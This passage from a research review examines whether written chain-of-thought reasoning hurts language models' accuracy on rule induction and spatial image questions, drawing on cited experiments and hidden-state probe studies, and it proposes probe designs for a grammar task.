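This mechanism can operate in a model only if the model writes or adopts a general rule and then follows it instead of the examples in its prompt. In the vehicle task, which is the clearest case, all the earlier vehicles and the feedback on them were still in GPT-4o's context, so it only had to look for a matching licence plate.

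Liu and colleagues tried to make this easier by replacing the plate with a 0 or 1 that always matched the vehicle's class. With reasoning, GPT-4o still failed to get a perfect pass within seven attempts in 29 of 30 trials. But when they kept the original plates and told the model to focus on them and check for earlier matches, it succeeded on the second pass in all 15 trials, with and without reasoning. The information was available throughout, and the model could use it while reasoning when the prompt directed it to the plates.

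Learning the exceptions is harder for people than for GPT-4o, because people have to memorise them. But looking for a general pattern had a benefit for GPT-4o, as it does for people. The model did better with reasoning on its first pass through the vehicles, when it had no earlier answers to look up.

*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a related weakness in 16 models on nine tasks with a hidden rule. Direct answers were right 5.1 percentage points more often on average than answers after reasoning. In closer tests on two of the tasks, models were better at applying the true rule when the researchers supplied it than at finding it themselves. On one of these tasks, models both found and applied the rule correctly only 5.3% of the time but answered correctly after reasoning 16.7% of the time. They must often have reached the right answer despite stating a wrong rule.

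A reasoning model may overcome this by proposing several rules and checking them. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% on three of these tasks, compared with 26.5% for DeepSeek-V3 answering directly. Two other reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, did much worse.

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) report a larger disadvantage in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. They showed models short records of games such as chess and blackjack and asked for the rules. Most models identified more than 90% of the normal rules. On one unusual chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o were right 55% to 65% of the time, while reasoning models were right less than 25% of the time. However, the two groups of models also differ in other ways. For example, the DeepSeek reasoning model has 32 billion parameters, and the non-reasoning DeepSeek model has about twenty times as many.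 Every model also had to state the rule, so the task doesn't test knowledge that a model can use but not explain.

This mechanism carries over most clearly of the six. The vehicle task reproduces the human pattern, and the changes to the prompt show what the model was overlooking. We don't know how strongly the mechanism affects current models.

### A description that interferes with memory

A witness has to remember the face, whereas a model can still use the picture in its context. For similar interference to occur in a model, its written description would have to influence its answer more than the picture does.

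Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, tested 15 open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on spatial questions about pictures. To check whether the extra text itself lowered accuracy, Zhang replaced the reasoning in eight models with neutral text of the same length. Accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of direct answering. Showing the picture again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) found that models pay less attention to the picture as they reason, but this reduced attention doesn't seem to explain the losses with these short chains.

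Zhang then used pairs of pictures that differed only in which of two shapes was in front. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered directly, swapping the pictures lowered the share of answers that matched the original picture by 62.3 points. Next, Zhang had the model reason about the original picture, removed the conclusion from its reasoning, and swapped the pictures while keeping the rest of the text fixed. This time the swap changed that share by only 8.4 points. With mirrored photographs, the average effect across seven models also fell, from 69.6 points to 3.4.

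Zhang points out that a consistent reasoner should follow its own text, but this becomes a problem when the text is false. Zhang examined 3,014 questions that the seven models got right when answering directly but wrong after reasoning. In 57% of them, the last spatial relation in the text before the conclusion was false. In another 24%, the relation was true but the model drew the wrong answer from it. Reasoning also corrected 2,502 wrong answers on the same tests, so the net loss was much smaller.

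Zhang also trained a probe on the hidden states at the word where a model first stated which shape was in front. To keep the probe from relying on the model's claim, Zhang trained it on groups of chains that made the same claim. It identified the true order 88% to 93% of the time in three models, compared with 50% for guessing. The hidden states therefore still contained the correct information while the models wrote false statements. This is some of the best evidence for unused knowledge during reasoning, although it doesn't show whether the information remained when the models gave their final answers. Steering along the probe's direction did not improve overall accuracy.

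Reasoning did not lower the accuracy of six newer commercial models. In a harder version of the swap, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon followed the new picture even when it contradicted their correct description of the old one. Three others, which Zhang ran with reasoning turned off, followed their text instead, as the open models had. Some reasoning just before the answer may therefore help a model recheck the picture, but the two groups also differ in other ways.

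Interference carries over in changed form, with text competing against a picture that is still available. The best current models can largely avoid it.

### Limited working memory

People in the apartment experiments had to hold the facts in mind, but a model can reread them. Its written reasoning also serves as notes, which should reduce the effect of a memory limit. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) treats reasoning tokens as a kind of working memory and reports that models can do a task without them after training on it.

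A model can still have trouble using text far from its answer. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down before answering. Performance generally fell as this irrelevant text grew longer. When the researchers moved the models' real reasoning in front of the examples, so that it no longer separated them from the answer, accuracy rose substantially but stayed below that of direct answers, so distance explains only part of the loss.

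This seems to conflict with the finding that repeating "Let me think." helped Gemini recall facts. The results may differ because those facts were stored in Gemini's weights, whereas here the model had to find a pattern in examples that the extra text pushed further away. Guo and colleagues likewise attribute errors in long puzzles to weakening attention, though they didn't test that cause directly.

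The limit on how many facts people can hold in mind does not carry over to language models. Models are limited instead by how well they can use distant parts of a long text.

### Attention to one's own performance

Athletes and musicians can falter when they start to monitor movements they normally make without thinking. A model would show the equivalent effect if it did a task well when answering directly but worse after writing about how well it was doing.

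The closest evidence concerns self-doubt. *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt* (2025) describes a method that shortened the reasoning and cut the measured rate of self-doubt on MATH-500 from 62% to 38.2%. On GSM8K, which has easier problems, that rate rose from 5.9% to 17.2%, although the reasoning still became shorter. These results concern the length of the reasoning and don't establish whether doubt causes errors. Nyandwi and colleagues found that expressing doubt made almost no difference to accuracy on MATH-500.

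A direct test would have a model comment on either its own performance or something irrelevant before it answers, with both kinds of comment the same length. Until someone finds a difference between the two conditions, there is no good reason to think this mechanism carries over.

### Reasons built to defend a choice

A model can defend a choice only if an early answer shapes the reasoning that follows. Steering experiments by Cox and colleagues suggest that this happens on some simple questions, but defending a first answer can't explain how a model loses a correct one.

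Zhang found a different pattern on the spatial questions, where the models stuck to a statement they had just written rather than to the answer they had favoured at the start. In chains that lost a right answer, Zhang looked for the sentence after which the probability of that answer fell below 50% and stayed there. That sentence usually stated a spatial relation, and two to three sentences before it, the probability still averaged 73%. In the test with mirrored photographs, 125 of the fixed texts contained a false relation, and the picture did not correct any of them.

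Giving reasons may also change which features people rely on, as in the jam study. Zhang found a similar effect in language models, many of which treated the lower shape in a picture as the closer one when they answered directly. Reasoning weakened this tendency in all 13 models tested, which helped some of them because height was an unreliable clue. But after reasoning, two models relied less on the overlap between the shapes, a reliable clue that they had been using well.

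Both processes carry over in changed form. Models can generate reasons for the answer they initially favoured, but they can also switch to a wrong answer and keep it. Writing out reasons changes which clues they use, though not always for the worse.

### What a probe should find on the grammar task

Liu and colleagues compared prompts and did not probe hidden states, so they can't tell whether the right answers on the grammar task were overwritten or still present but unused. They do show that guessing doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's losses. A model that only guesses again should gain about as many correct answers as it loses, but GPT-4o had a net loss of about 1,000 of the 4,400.

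To probe hidden states, researchers would need an open model that does well without reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B was right on only 65.9% of the strings. If it represented some answers and guessed the rest, more than half of its right answers would have been guesses. Researchers should therefore ask each question several times without reasoning and keep those that the model nearly always gets right.

One probe would read the hidden state just before the reasoning, and another would read it just before the stated answer. Both should predict whether a string really follows the rules, and researchers should test them on grammars not used to train them.

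If answers are yes or no, a probe trained only on wrong answers could score 100% by detecting the stated answer and reversing it, because the right answer is always the opposite. Researchers can avoid this, as Zhang did, by comparing only chains that end in the same answer. Among chains that end in "no", for example, the probe would have to separate strings that follow the rules from strings that don't. The table shows the expected AUROC within such a group.

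| When the probe reads the hidden state | Overwriting | Unused knowledge | The prompt, not the reasoning, changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the reasoning | Well above 0.5 | Well above 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Just before the stated answer | About 0.5 | Well above 0.5 | About 0.5 |

To support overwriting, the later probe should also work in chains where the model reasoned about the strings without writing a false rule. Even then, the right answer could be readable at earlier tokens, because their hidden states don't change. Overwriting would mean only that the right answer no longer reaches the token where the model answers.

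Researchers could also delete the false rule and let the model answer again. If the right answer returns, the rule probably caused the error. But this test can't show whether the rule overwrote the model's knowledge or left it unused, because the example strings are still in the prompt and the model could work out the answer again from them. Zhang's probe results make unused knowledge somewhat more likely on the grammar task too, but that probe read the hidden states while the models were writing a false claim, and the question on the grammar task is whether the knowledge remains when they answer.
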